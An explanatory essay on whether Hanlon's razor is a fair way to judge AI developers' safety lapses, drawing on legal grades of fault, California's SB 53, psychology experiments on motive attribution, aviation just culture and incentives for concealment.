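# Why Hanlon's razor is a poor guide to AI developers' safety conduct

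## What Hanlon's razor says

Hanlon's razor is a rule of thumb for explaining other people's mistakes: "Never attribute to malice that which is adequately explained by stupidity." In philosophy, a razor is a principle for eliminating unlikely explanations. Hanlon's razor is named after Ockham's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations to complicated ones. It is a form of charitable interpretation, which means choosing the least blameworthy reading that fits the facts.

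Hanlon's razor bears on how the public judges AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. When one of them skips a safety test, ignores a warning, reports an incident late or drops a promise, outsiders have to interpret what it did. Some would presume carelessness, as the razor advises, while others worry that this presumption protects companies with something to hide. Some would look first at what the company stood to gain, and others would judge the conduct without judging the motive. These people disagree partly about the evidence, but much of their disagreement is about what "malice" and "stupidity" mean.

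Hanlon's razor comes from a joke book, Arthur Bloch's *Murphy's Law Book Two* (1980). Bloch had published a collection of sayings in the spirit of Murphy's law (whatever can go wrong will go wrong), and readers could enter their own laws in a contest for the sequel. Robert J. Hanlon of Scranton, Pennsylvania, submitted this one and won ten copies of the book. The blog post *Hanlon's Razor* (2001) attributes this account to an email its author received from Hanlon's friend Joseph Bigler. Hanlon was a computer programmer at the Tobyhanna Army Depot, a detail that the web page *hanlons razor* (2024) credits to the author Mardy Grothe, who spoke to Hanlon's widow and son. The entry *Hanlon's Razor* in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, calls the saying a favourite of hackers and points to a similar, older line in Robert Heinlein's novella "Logic of Empire" (1941). Heinlein calls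 the mistake the "devil theory", and one of the novella's characters objects: "You have attributed conditions to villainy that simply result from stupidity."

### A sharper version

The saying doesn't specify what counts as stupidity or how much evidence it takes to abandon that explanation. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne and the psychologist Peter Ditto, who knew of no earlier scholarly work on the razor, proposed a more precise version in *Hanlon's Razor* (2021). Their rule applies when an observer could plausibly attribute an error to either malice or stupidity. Under it, the observer should never blame a moral defect if an epistemic one, a defect in the person's knowledge or reasoning, adequately explains the error.

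Hanlon's razor is a defeasible presumption, so the observer starts by assuming stupidity and abandons that assumption if the evidence rules it out. "Never" is therefore weaker than it sounds, and much depends on what counts as "adequately" explained. The presumption also has a limited range. It is unnecessary when a person gets a simple sum wrong, because malice hardly comes to mind, and it should not be used when a person cannot see that torturing innocent people for pleasure is wrong, because stupidity is not enough to explain that. Ballantyne and Ditto keep the razor for the cases in between. A developer that misprints a date in a safety report is close to the first case, and one that forged its test results would be close to the second. A skipped test falls somewhere in the middle, at least until more facts come out.

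Within that middle range, an observer who follows the razor will accuse fewer innocent people but excuse more guilty ones. Ballantyne and Ditto are unsure that this trade-off is always worthwhile, and they warn that dishonest people can exploit it.

### What counts as malice

Ballantyne and Ditto read "malice" very broadly, to include pride, lack of compassion and unwarranted self-interest as well as cruelty and hatred. They acknowledge in a footnote that the word normally means an evil intention to harm. They defend the broader reading by noting that people sometimes use the razor to answer charges of prejudice or selfishness, where nobody has suggested a wish to hurt anyone. They read "stupidity" just as broadly, to include poor reasoning, lapses of attention, missing information, failure to look for evidence, and even flawless reasoning in misleading circumstances.

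Skipping a safety test can count as both stupidity and malice. It counts as stupidity because the developer failed to look for evidence. It also counts as malice if the developer skipped the test to beat a rival to market and had no good excuse, because that is unwarranted self-interest.

The choice of definition can therefore settle the case before anyone has looked at the facts. On the everyday meaning, applying the razor clears practically every AI developer in advance, since few critics think these companies want their models to hurt people. On Ballantyne and Ditto's meaning, applying it presumes that the company did not put its own advantage ahead of other people's safety, which is usually what is in dispute. It is easy to confuse the two meanings, but the fact that a company didn't want anyone to get hurt doesn't show that it made an honest mistake.

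Californian law gives malice a third meaning. Under section 3294 of the state's Civil Code, as reproduced by the legal reference site FindLaw, a court may award punitive damages for malice. Malice includes intent to injure, but also "despicable" conduct in wilful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others, so the plaintiff does not have to prove intent to injure.

### The grades of fault

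Criminal law distinguishes more kinds of fault than malice and stupidity. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a pattern for state legislatures, has four grades of fault, and most US states use them, according to the institute's site, The ALI Adviser. The grades are useful here as vocabulary for describing a developer's fault, even when the developer has committed no crime.

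In an invented example, a developer has a safety policy, a published statement of the tests it will run and the dangers that will lead it to add safeguards or stop. In the policy, the developer promises to test whether each new model will help strangers break into computer systems. It then releases a model without running that test, and criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's network. The example has several versions, which differ only in the state of mind of the executive who approved the release.

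- **Purpose.** The executive wants attacks like this to happen and skips the test so that nobody will stop the release. In the Code's terms, the harm is the executive's "conscious object".
- **Knowledge.** The executive does not want an attack. But early users have already got working break-in tools out of the model, and the executive is practically certain that somebody will do damage with them.
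- **Recklessness.** An engineer has written a memo: the previous model nearly failed this test and the new one is much stronger. The executive reads it, understands that there is a serious risk, and goes ahead to keep the launch date.
- **Negligence.** Nobody writes a memo. The executive assumes that the previous model's results still hold, although the training has changed and any competent developer would have seen that they might not.
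- **No fault.** A testing contractor with a good record sends a full and convincing set of results for a test that it never ran. The executive checks them as a careful person would and believes them.

The last version falls below the four grades of culpability in the *Model Penal Code*. Under the Code's section on mistakes, an error of fact is a defence if it rules out the state of mind that the offence requires.

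Under the Code, recklessness means disregarding a risk that is both substantial and unjustifiable, so awareness of a risk alone does not make someone reckless. If the executive had rushed the new model out because criminals were already exploiting a hole in the old one, the same decision after the same memo might involve no fault at all. The Code also limits negligence to gross departures from reasonable care. For developers, "carelessness" is a more convenient and slightly wider term. It means failing to notice or guard against a risk that a competent developer would have noticed.

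The Code also applies these grades separately to each element of an offence. The reckless executive skipped the test on purpose but was reckless about the hospital. A critic who calls the decision deliberate and a defender who says nobody meant any harm can both be right, but they will keep misunderstanding each other until one asks which element the other means.

Wilful blindness is suspecting an unwelcome fact and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it, as when an executive suspects that the model would fail a test and so skips the test. Under the Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless the person actually believes that it does not exist. Wilful blindness is very hard for outsiders to tell from negligence, because in both cases there is no test result.

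Hanlon's razor leaves a gap in the middle of this scale. "Malice" in the everyday sense fits purpose, and "stupidity" fits negligence and honest error, but recklessness doesn't clearly fit either word. A company that hurries a product out despite a warning is reckless, if it is at fault at all. Where a law is silent about the state of mind it requires, the Code's default is to require at least recklessness, so negligence is not enough for guilt. That default depends on awareness of the risk and has little to do with a wish to harm.

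The drafters also made the grades overlap, so that proof of purpose, knowledge or recklessness satisfies a requirement of negligence. An outsider who shows that any competent developer would have run the test has therefore shown at least carelessness, but whether there was more remains open. Someone who applies the razor at that point concludes that there was only carelessness, because carelessness adequately explains the facts, when the evidence has established only a minimum.

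Companies pose a further problem because knowledge is scattered among their employees. An engineer may write a memo about a risk, and the executive may never open it. California's punitive damages rule requires that an officer, director or managing agent of the corporation had the guilty state of mind. The same convention makes sense outside court, so "what the developer knew" should mean what the people with authority over the decision knew.

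### Knowledge at the time and candour afterwards

How a developer behaves after something goes wrong is a separate question from how much it was at fault in the release, but people who invoke the razor tend to answer both at once. Concealment means knowingly withholding or misstating information that others are entitled to or were promised. A developer can do this whatever its grade of fault in the release, even if it had none.

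| When the model went out, the people in charge… | Afterwards they give a full account | Afterwards they conceal |
|---|---|---|
| had taken reasonable care | an accident, openly reported | an accident, then a cover-up |
| missed a risk they should have seen | a blunder, openly reported | a blunder, then a cover-up |
| saw the risk and went ahead without good reason | a gamble, openly reported | a gamble, then a cover-up |

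A company might hide an accident because it is embarrassing, or admit to a gamble because the facts were about to come out anyway. So neither a cover-up nor a frank apology proves whether the original decision was reckless.

California's legislature drew the same distinction in Senate Bill 53, its 2025 law on the largest AI developers. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer violates the law if it fails to follow its own published safety framework, and commits a separate violation if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about whether it did. The ban on such statements exempts those made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so it allows for honest error too. A spokesperson who tells reporters that the test took place may be lying, or may have trusted a colleague who was wrong.

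Conduct that began as a mistake can become recklessness or concealment once the people in charge know about it. Suppose the release on Monday was merely careless, and on Thursday the staff discover that nobody ran the test. From Thursday on, the people in charge know. If they leave the untested model online without a good reason, they are being reckless, and if they leave a false public statement standing, they are concealing what they know.

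### How much outsiders can see

Safety conduct is what a developer does about the dangers of its models, which includes testing and monitoring the models, heeding warnings, keeping its promises and telling others what went wrong. California's Senate Bill 53 turns parts of this into legal duties. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. But the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, though they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The office does not have to publish an anonymised yearly summary of incidents until January 2027.

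Outside such laws, outsiders may be unable to find out whether a test took place. China Economic Review reported in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies since 2021. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine had results out by launch day. The companies may have tested the other 826 privately, so outsiders cannot tell which tests were skipped and which were just not published. Ballantyne and Ditto's rule starts from an error that needs explaining, and outsiders cannot be sure that one occurred here.

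Western companies are also fairly opaque. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 mostly American developers on 100 indicators, many of them unrelated to safety. The average score was 41, down 17 points in a year, though some of that fall may be because the researchers made several indicators harder. Of the companies they approached, 30% agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

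Developers have reasons for withholding information other than hiding fault. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The company's answer is to give outside evaluators deep access and let them publish their conclusions. One of these evaluators is METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works on such investigations, doubts that publishing conclusions is enough. Cotra describes a "massive information asymmetry" between the companies and outside scientists, and finds the companies' public claims about loss-of-control risk too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove.

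METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it could disclose that the report had been redacted. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR adds that even people who had seen this evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in more than one way.

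## The case for presuming carelessness

Outsiders who can see only part of what a developer did have to start from some presumption, and there are two main reasons to presume carelessness. First, if observers tend to suspect worse motives than the evidence supports, a rule that pushes the other way should bring them closer to the truth. Second, people who expect blame hide their mistakes, and then nobody learns from them.

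### Whether people suspect too much malice

Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from political disputes. The social psychologist Glenn Reeder and his colleagues asked American supporters and opponents of the Iraq war to describe each other's motives, and found the same bias on both sides. Reeder told a newspaper, quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2007), that people find it hard to accept that anyone could disagree with them in good faith. *Hanlon's Razor*, by Ballantyne and Ditto, draws on a 2005 paper by Reeder and colleagues in which participants tended to attribute self-interest and other bad motives to their opponents. The people most involved in the issue showed this tendency most strongly. If the same holds for AI, the people who follow developers' safety conduct most closely will be the quickest to suspect hidden motives, although they also know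 the most about it.

In *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014) asked 285 American Democrats and Republicans what motivates a party in conflict with the other. Some participants rated their own party and the rest rated the opposing party, on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated their own party as motivated more by love of its members (4.47) than by hatred of the other side (3.63), but the opposing party as motivated more by hatred (4.56) than by love (3.53). The researchers found the same asymmetry among 497 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians, though the Palestinians rated hatred almost as high as love on their own side.

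Democrats and Republicans disagree about what drives the Republican party, so at least one side is wrong. It may not be the accusers, because people may also flatter their own side. Waytz and colleagues state explicitly that by "bias" they mean a tendency to respond in a certain way, not an error.

In a later experiment, the researchers offered some of 331 Democrats and Republicans money for judging the other party accurately. Without the offer, participants rated the other party's hatred at 5.27 and its love at 3.89. With the offer, they rated hatred at 4.35 and love at 4.70, reversing the usual order. This is encouraging for the razor's defenders because it suggests that harsh judgements of opponents are partly a habit people can drop. But it doesn't show that the paid answers were more accurate. The payment also rewarded accuracy, whereas applying the razor means preferring a particular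 answer.

Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, noted that nobody had yet replicated the asymmetry. In their surveys of Democrats and Republicans, people who felt more threatened by the other party viewed its motives more negatively, but did not view their own party's motives any differently. Someone who thinks AI developers are endangering everyone's lives may react the same way. The finding is a correlation, though, and sometimes the other side has given people good reason to feel threatened.

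The experiments in *The worst-motive fallacy* (Walmsley and O'Madagain, 2020) instead told participants the motives in advance, using short stories about characters who have both a good and a bad reason for a plan. In one story, a politician wants to hire an unemployed engineer, partly to help him and partly so that he will send her opponent's supporters misleading messages about the date of the vote. The engineer refuses to send the messages. Participants predicted whether the politician would then hire him for ordinary work or hire a hacker to mislead the voters. They also rated how good or bad each motive was and reported what they would do themselves.

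In the first experiment, which had 323 participants, the worse a participant rated a motive compared with its rival, the more likely they were to expect the character to act on it. The second experiment had 967 participants and added eight stories to the original four, but the effect did not appear across the full set. It did appear in the original four, and Walmsley and O'Madagain suggest that it was absent from the new stories because participants found the good motives in them more extreme than the bad ones. That explanation is plausible, but it comes from an analysis they had not planned. They also had to exclude 41% of the responses, and they warn readers to treat the results with that in mind.

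Even the original result gives the razor limited support. One character wants to go into town to buy his neighbour a present and also to beat and rob a pensioner. Expecting the worst of him is hardly a fallacy. The participants knew about his bad motive, while disputes about a developer are often over whether there was one. Participants also expected the characters to behave worse than they would themselves, and this second finding held up better across the twelve stories. It could mean that people think too badly of others or too well of themselves.

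In a well-known experiment reported in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a story about a company chairman. A vice-president tells him that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care about the environment and just wants the profit. Of those who read this version, 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally. The others read the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and 77% of them said he did not help the environment intentionally. A second experiment, about a lieutenant who sends soldiers into or out of the line of fire, produced a similar split. Across the two experiments, participants gave the harmful characters an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 out of 6 for praise.

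Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder repeated the chairman experiment with a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany (*Quantifying the Knobe effect*, 2026) and found an even wider gap than in the original park study. In their sample, 90.5% called the harm intentional and 92.5% said the help was unintentional.

Philosophers disagree about whether these respondents are making a mistake. But the chairman knows that the harm will follow, which puts him well above negligence on the scale of fault, so the respondents have not mistaken carelessness for malice, the error the razor is meant to correct. Knobe's result suggests that when people hear that a company foresaw some harm and went ahead, many will conclude that it caused the harm on purpose. An AI developer that took a reckless gamble could be wrongly accused of intending the harm, but calling its conduct mere carelessness would also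 be wrong.

There is also evidence that people already do much of what the razor recommends. *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil* (Hartman, Hester and Gray, 2022) reports four studies with 1,660 participants, one of them with a representative sample of Americans. In the first, 481 liberals and conservatives estimated how many people on each side fitted descriptions such as "illogical" or "have bad intentions", from 1 (almost no one) to 7 (almost everyone). They rated their opponents 4.44 for unintelligence and 3.67 for immorality. Liberals and conservatives did not differ in this, and the pattern held when North Carolinians judged how each side had voted on six amendments to the state constitution.

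This counts against the idea that people assume malice first and need a rule to make them consider stupidity. It doesn't refute the claim that people see too much malice. Participants still rated their opponents as more immoral (3.67 on average) than their own side (2.46), and 3.67 could be too high.

Theorists of blame are divided on the same question. Some cite experiments in which participants read about a man who causes an accident while speeding home in a rainstorm. He is rushing to hide either cocaine from his parents or an anniversary present for them. If the cocaine makes people judge the accident itself more harshly, that looks like bias. As *Partisan Animosity as Blame* explains, other theorists reply that people in such studies may be reasoning sensibly with very little information. Outsiders who judge AI developers often have little information too. A company's past record may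 be the best evidence they have about why it skipped a particular test, even if that evidence is weak.

### How common bad faith has to be

Even if people suspect malice too often, the razor could overcorrect. Suppose developers skip 100 tests, 30 of them in bad faith, and carelessness could explain what the public knows about every one. Someone who follows the razor attributes all 100 omissions to carelessness and is wrong 30 times. A critic who alleges bad faith in 50 cases chosen at random will be wrong about 50 times, with 35 false accusations and 15 missed cases. To make fewer than 30 errors with 50 accusations, the critic would have to catch at least 26 of the 30 bad-faith cases. But if 60 of the 100 tests were skipped in bad faith, following the razor would produce 60 errors, while accusing at random would still produce about 50.

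The argument from accuracy therefore depends on how common bad faith is and how well critics can tell it from carelessness. It also treats mistaking carelessness for bad faith as no more or less serious than the reverse, which may be wrong. Ballantyne and Ditto see no reason to assume that stupidity is the more common cause. One side in a dispute may be right, so that there is no error to explain. Some people do act from bad motives, and some errors have both causes. Their example is Richard Nixon's order to break into the office of a whistleblower's psychiatrist, which was plausibly both stupid and bad. They also doubt that a saying changes people's judgement much, since warning people about a bias usually doesn't remove it.

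One argument for presuming carelessness is that a person with a bad character can still make a mistake for unrelated reasons. A developer may be greedy, and its critics may have good evidence of that, but a test could still be missing because an engineer misread the schedule.

### Why AI developers might deserve the presumption

Whether or not stupidity is more common than malice everywhere, the razor's defenders only need honest error to be especially common among AI developers, and there are several reasons to think it might be.

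AI safety methods are immature. Anthropic acknowledged in its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that nobody yet knew how to train very powerful AI systems to be robustly helpful, honest and harmless. An engineer who leaves out a standard check in a mature field such as bridge building has few excuses, but AI researchers still disagree about which tests are informative, so competent people will sometimes choose the wrong ones. This defence is weaker for a company's leaders, who know that the methods are immature. If they believe that nobody can properly test a powerful model and release it anyway without good reason, they are aware of the risk, which is closer to recklessness than to carelessness.

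The companies have also grown quickly, which makes innocent mistakes more likely. New staff don't know the procedures, teams reorganise, and each team may assume that another ran a given test. Rapid growth explains a single lapse better than a repeated one, because managers choose how fast to grow and can see after the first lapse that their procedures haven't kept up.

Hindsight and expertise can mislead critics too. Ballantyne and Ditto describe the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of thinking about a subject from the position of someone who knows less. A safety researcher who has spent years on a particular danger may assume that it was also obvious to the developer and conclude that the developer ignored it, when the developer may never have considered it. Ballantyne and Ditto advise talking to the other side to find out how it reached its view, which is good advice for critics whom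 the developer will talk to.

The sincerity of many AI developers also supports presuming carelessness. Many people work at these companies because they worry about AI, and the former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic in 2021 gave safety as a main reason. Such people are unlikely to be indifferent to the dangers. But their sincerity is weak evidence against recklessness, the grade of fault between malice and carelessness. People who sincerely believe that the world is safer with their company in the lead have a reason to take risks to keep it there. The most worried staff may also have no say over releases.

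The last argument is that a catastrophe would harm the developers' leaders too. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If they believe it, they have the same interest as everyone else in not losing control of their models, and nobody would knowingly cause their own death to improve a product launch.

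This is a strong argument against purpose and against knowledge, in the sense of practical certainty, but a much weaker one against recklessness. Drivers who speed endanger themselves too, and they do it anyway because they expect to get away with it. A leader who thinks a rival will build the same system regardless may not see holding back as any safer. The argument also covers only disasters large enough to reach the leaders. When criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's network, or a developer reports an incident a month late, the leaders do not share the harm in the same way. The signatures are also evidence that leaders were aware of the danger, so a developer whose chief executive signed the statement can't easily claim that nobody there had thought of it.

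### From individuals to companies

Apart from Knobe's experiment about a chairman, the experiments are about individuals and political or national groups, and Ballantyne and Ditto introduce the razor with the example of a neighbour who has the wrong opinions at a barbecue. None of the experiments tested how people judge a company with lawyers, records and a press office. The bias, if there is one, belongs to the observer, so people could easily show it when they judge companies too. The switch from individuals to companies makes more difference to how well stupidity explains the conduct.

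A neighbour can make a mistake because one person wasn't paying attention. At a company, several people usually have to miss a problem, or one has to miss it and the others have to trust that person. This can happen innocently, especially before a rushed launch, but an innocent explanation becomes harder to believe as more people handle the decision and more time passes. If a developer discovers the day after a release that nobody ran a promised test, carelessness is a natural explanation. If the test still hasn't been run six months later, after three teams have asked about it, "nobody noticed" is no longer an adequate explanation, so the razor no longer applies.

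AI developers also often have test logs, messages and minutes that show what their managers knew, whereas a neighbour can't prove what she was thinking at a barbecue. Outsiders may need a presumption until those records come out, but they need it less afterwards.

A company's explanation of its own conduct deserves less trust than a neighbour's spontaneous answer, because lawyers and press officers with professional reasons to protect the company may have written and approved it. But a developer's silence is weak evidence of bad faith, because lawyers may advise even an innocent company to stay quiet in case a plaintiff uses an apology in court.

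### What blame does to reporting

Ballantyne and Ditto consider a second defence, that a charitable reading may be worth adopting even if it is sometimes wrong, because people who blame a conflict on the other side's motives tend to be less cooperative, civil and tolerant. They illustrate this with a story Joe Biden told at Yale in 2015. As a young senator, Biden complained that his colleague Jesse Helms, who was fighting a disability bill, didn't care about disabled people. The majority leader, Mike Mansfield, replied that Helms and his wife had adopted a disabled boy after seeing his picture in a newspaper. He advised Biden to question another man's judgement but never his motives.

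Ballantyne and Ditto find this argument unproven as well. It is unclear whether thinking about the razor makes people kinder, and a charge of stupidity can hurt more than a charge of malice if the target is proud of being clever, as AI researchers may well be. Some mistakes also seem so easy to avoid that stupidity itself looks like a moral failing. Many observers would react this way to a rich company that forgot a basic safety test, and negligence law partly supports that view.

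Aviation offers more practical evidence. Its safety specialists try to maintain a "just culture", in which staff can report honest mistakes without fear of punishment but remain answerable for serious misconduct. They do this because most errors do no damage the first time. A pilot who misreads a confusing instruction and lands safely may be the only person who knows it is confusing. If pilots could lose their licence for reporting such an error, the airline will probably never hear about it, and the next pilot may be less lucky.

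The United States has had a confidential system of this kind since 1976. NASA runs it for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, so that reports go to an agency with no power to punish. NASA removes the names before it shares its findings. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence.

Denmark shows how much difference such protection may make. A 2001 law gave its air traffic controllers confidentiality and immunity when they reported incidents. Reports rose from about 15 in the year before the new system to more than 900 in its first year. The law also made reporting compulsory, so immunity can't explain the whole increase, and a rise in reports does not prove that flying became safer. Still, the controllers are unlikely to have become that much more careless in a year, so most such incidents had probably gone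 unreported before.

The same reasoning applies inside an AI developer. An engineer who realises she used the wrong version of a model in a safety test should be able to tell her manager without losing her job, since otherwise the company may rely on a worthless result. It also applies to some extent between companies and the public. If critics respond to every incident report OpenAI publishes by accusing it of bad faith, other developers will have a reason to publish fewer.

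But just culture has limits that the razor lacks. EU Regulation 376/2014, on reporting in civil aviation, protects staff whose decisions were in keeping with their training and experience, but it does not protect gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. The American scheme excludes deliberate violations, crimes and accidents. Both therefore require someone to find out what kind of fault was involved instead of presuming it was carelessness.

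These schemes also mainly protect individuals, such as pilots, controllers and mechanics, who have little power over their employers. Being lenient with an engineer who admits a mistake is compatible with being strict with the executives who set the deadline. Leniency may even help hold those executives to account, because the engineer's report is often how anyone learns about the deadline.

For companies, the Federal Aviation Administration has a separate voluntary disclosure programme. An airline can avoid a fine for an unintentional violation if it tells the regulator promptly, before the regulator learns of it. The airline must also stop the violation at once and carry out a lasting fix that satisfies the regulator. An AI developer that met similar conditions would have a good claim to leniency, but under the razor, a developer that had disclosed nothing could get the same benefit of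 the doubt.

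## The case that this presumption rewards concealment

A developer that can get the benefit of the doubt without disclosing anything has less reason to disclose. In *Hanlon's Razor*, Ballantyne and Ditto call this kind of problem a "dark side" of the principle. The razor applies only when stupidity is a plausible explanation, and the person under suspicion can affect how plausible it looks. Someone who acted from a bad motive can pretend to have been confused or uninformed and hope observers settle for the milder charge. Ballantyne and Ditto summarize the tactic in a "cynical maxim" for bad actors: "Never admit to malice when stupidity will suffice." People who follow it give up some of their reputation for competence to protect their reputation for decency.

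An AI developer that passed off a deliberate choice as a mistake would hurt its reputation, because it sells competence. But admitting that it consciously disregarded other people's safety may hurt it more, since it may then face punitive damages in California. The pretence is also easier for a company than for an individual who has to keep it up face to face. A developer can say in a statement that somebody overlooked a report, and outsiders without access to its records can't easily show otherwise.

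### When an excuse pays

Suppose a developer has a report showing that its new model is more dangerous than it told the public. Withholding the report lets the launch go ahead on time, which is worth 10 units to the developer. Outsiders have a 30% chance of discovering the report. If they do, the developer suffers a penalty of 100 units if they judge that it withheld the report deliberately, but only 20 if they judge that it was careless. The penalty could be a fine, lost customers or a stricter law.

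Suppose a developer gains 10 by withholding a report and has a 30% chance of getting caught. If outsiders recognise the withholding as deliberate, the penalty is 100, so the expected penalty is 30 and the developer loses 20 on average. If they accept the excuse of carelessness, the penalty is 20, so the expected penalty is 6 and the developer gains 4 on average. The developer's conduct and its chance of getting caught are the same in both cases, so it benefits from withholding only when observers excuse it as carelessness.

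Observers can remove this advantage without assuming the worst. If they recognise deliberate withholding with probability *q*, the expected penalty is 0.3 × (100*q* + 20(1 − *q*)) = 6 + 24*q*. This reaches 10 when *q* is one sixth, so in this example observers need to recognise only slightly more than one deliberate case in six. The razor's defenders can fairly reply that sensible people would recognise that many, because they drop the presumption once the evidence rules out carelessness. But a developer that plans to withhold a report can also plan to leave little evidence of its motive.

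Raising the chance of discovery above 50% would also remove the incentive to withhold, even when observers were lenient. A penalty of more than about 33 for careless omissions would have the same effect, but it would treat honest mistakes more harshly.

This is compatible with the evidence from aviation that leniency encourages reporting. A company that withholds a report gains partly by avoiding blame for the contents. Leniency towards companies that come forward reduces that gain, but leniency towards companies that get caught encourages concealment by reducing the penalty. Under the disclosure programme for airlines, only those that come forward get leniency, whereas under the razor companies that get caught receive it too.

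The numbers are invented, and few executives would do the sum explicitly. But there is some experimental evidence that people exploit what an observer can't see. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann 2013) describes a game that the economists Ockenfels and Werner ran with 701 members of the public through the website of the German newspaper *Die Welt*. Players decided how much to give a stranger out of either €1,000 or €3,000. A player with €3,000 who gave exactly €500 would seem to have split the smaller sum equally, provided the stranger didn't know which sum it was. When strangers would find out, 2.6% of players gave exactly €500 from the larger sum, compared with 7.6% when they wouldn't. The chance to seem fair roughly tripled this behaviour, but the great majority of players didn't take it.

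People also exploit the possibility of an honest mistake. *Motivated Errors* (Exley and Kessler, 2024) reports evidence from three sets of experiments, with thousands of participants, that people make errors that suit them and use possible confusion as a justification, even in a simple task that left little scope for error. In *A Comment on "Motivated Errors" by Exley and Kessler (2024)*, Auer, Ulasik and Holzmeister regenerated all the reported results from the original data and code, though they criticised the code as poorly annotated. If company staff behave similarly, they make some mistakes partly because those mistakes will be easy to excuse.

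### Adequate and likely explanations

The razor can also protect concealment when nobody is pretending to be careless, because it only requires carelessness to explain the facts "adequately". Carelessness meets that standard if it could well have caused an omission, even if another explanation is more likely.

Suppose a developer's public safety report leaves out an unfavourable test result, and an observer who knows the industry thinks one such omission in five is deliberate. Out of 500 omissions, 100 would be deliberate and 400 careless. The observer then learns that the result is also missing from the developer's filing with a regulator. Suppose this happens in 60% of the deliberate cases and 20% of the careless ones. That leaves 60 deliberate cases and 80 careless ones, so the probability that the omission was deliberate rises from 20% to 43%.

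Next, the observer finds that the result is also missing from a summary for business customers, which different staff compiled from the original data. If this second sign is independent of the first and is again three times as likely under concealment as under carelessness, 36 deliberate cases and 16 careless ones remain, so the odds of concealment are now 9 to 4, a probability of 69%. In general, the observer multiplies the starting odds by how many times as likely each independent sign is under concealment, which here gives ¼ × 3 × 3.

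Carelessness could still explain everything the observer has seen in the remaining 52 cases, but it is the true explanation in only 16. An observer who attributed all 52 to carelessness because it was an adequate explanation would be wrong about 36.

The razor becomes unnecessary if "adequately" means "with a high enough probability", as a defender could say it should. Observers would have to compare the probabilities before they knew whether the razor applied, and by then they would already know which explanation is likelier. Ballantyne and Ditto's version allows for this reading, since evidence can defeat their presumption.

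Critics should apply the same arithmetic before alleging concealment. After only one sign, carelessness is still more likely, so a critic who alleges concealment at that point will be wrong more often than right. The starting odds also matter a great deal. If they were 1 to 20, both signs together would raise them only to 9 to 20, a 31% probability of concealment. The experiments on over-attributing malice are a reason for critics to check that their starting odds aren't too high.

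An observer can also easily overestimate a second sign, because the two signs may share a cause. Suppose the staff often copied the customer summary from the regulatory filing instead of using the original data. One slip would then explain both omissions. Among the 80 careless cases in which the result was missing from the filing, it might be missing from the summary in 40 instead of 16. If the 36 deliberate cases stayed the same, the probability of concealment would be 36 in 76, or 47%, hardly more than before the observer saw the summary.

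Lapses at one company often share a cause, such as an overworked lawyer or a faulty database, and a series of them can look planned. Critics who count each lapse as independent evidence will become certain too quickly. Deliberate omissions can also share a cause, such as an instruction to leave a result out everywhere. The observer therefore has to ask how much more likely the second omission is under concealment than under error, given that the first has happened.

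### Choosing not to know

A developer that avoids finding out about a danger has less to conceal and can truthfully say it didn't know. This is wilful blindness. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) reports the best-known experiment on something like it. "Moral wiggle room" is uncertainty that lets people act selfishly without seeing themselves, or being seen, as selfish.

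In the basic version, participants chose between option A, which paid them $6 and a stranger $1, and option B, which paid both people $5. Seventy-four percent chose B, giving up a dollar so that the stranger would get four more.

Other participants knew that A would pay them $6 and B $5, but didn't know what the stranger would get. The stranger's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, and if they were swapped, A was better for both people. Participants could find out by clicking a button at no cost, but 44% didn't click, and 86% of those chose A. Among those who clicked and learned that A would hurt the stranger, only 25% chose it. Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair to others or to themselves.

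The finding has held up fairly well. In a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed it with a double-blind experiment. In *Ignorance by Choice*, Vu and colleagues (2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this type and found that 40% of participants avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when they were given it.

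The rate of willful ignorance varies widely, however, from 16% to 73% across 14 published studies covered in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025), which also lists several settings in which researchers found no effect. Two of the influences it reviews matter for AI developers. Time pressure, which developers face when they race to release a model, makes people more likely to stay ignorant. Ignorance can also protect a decision-maker from blame, so observers sometimes reward people for not looking.

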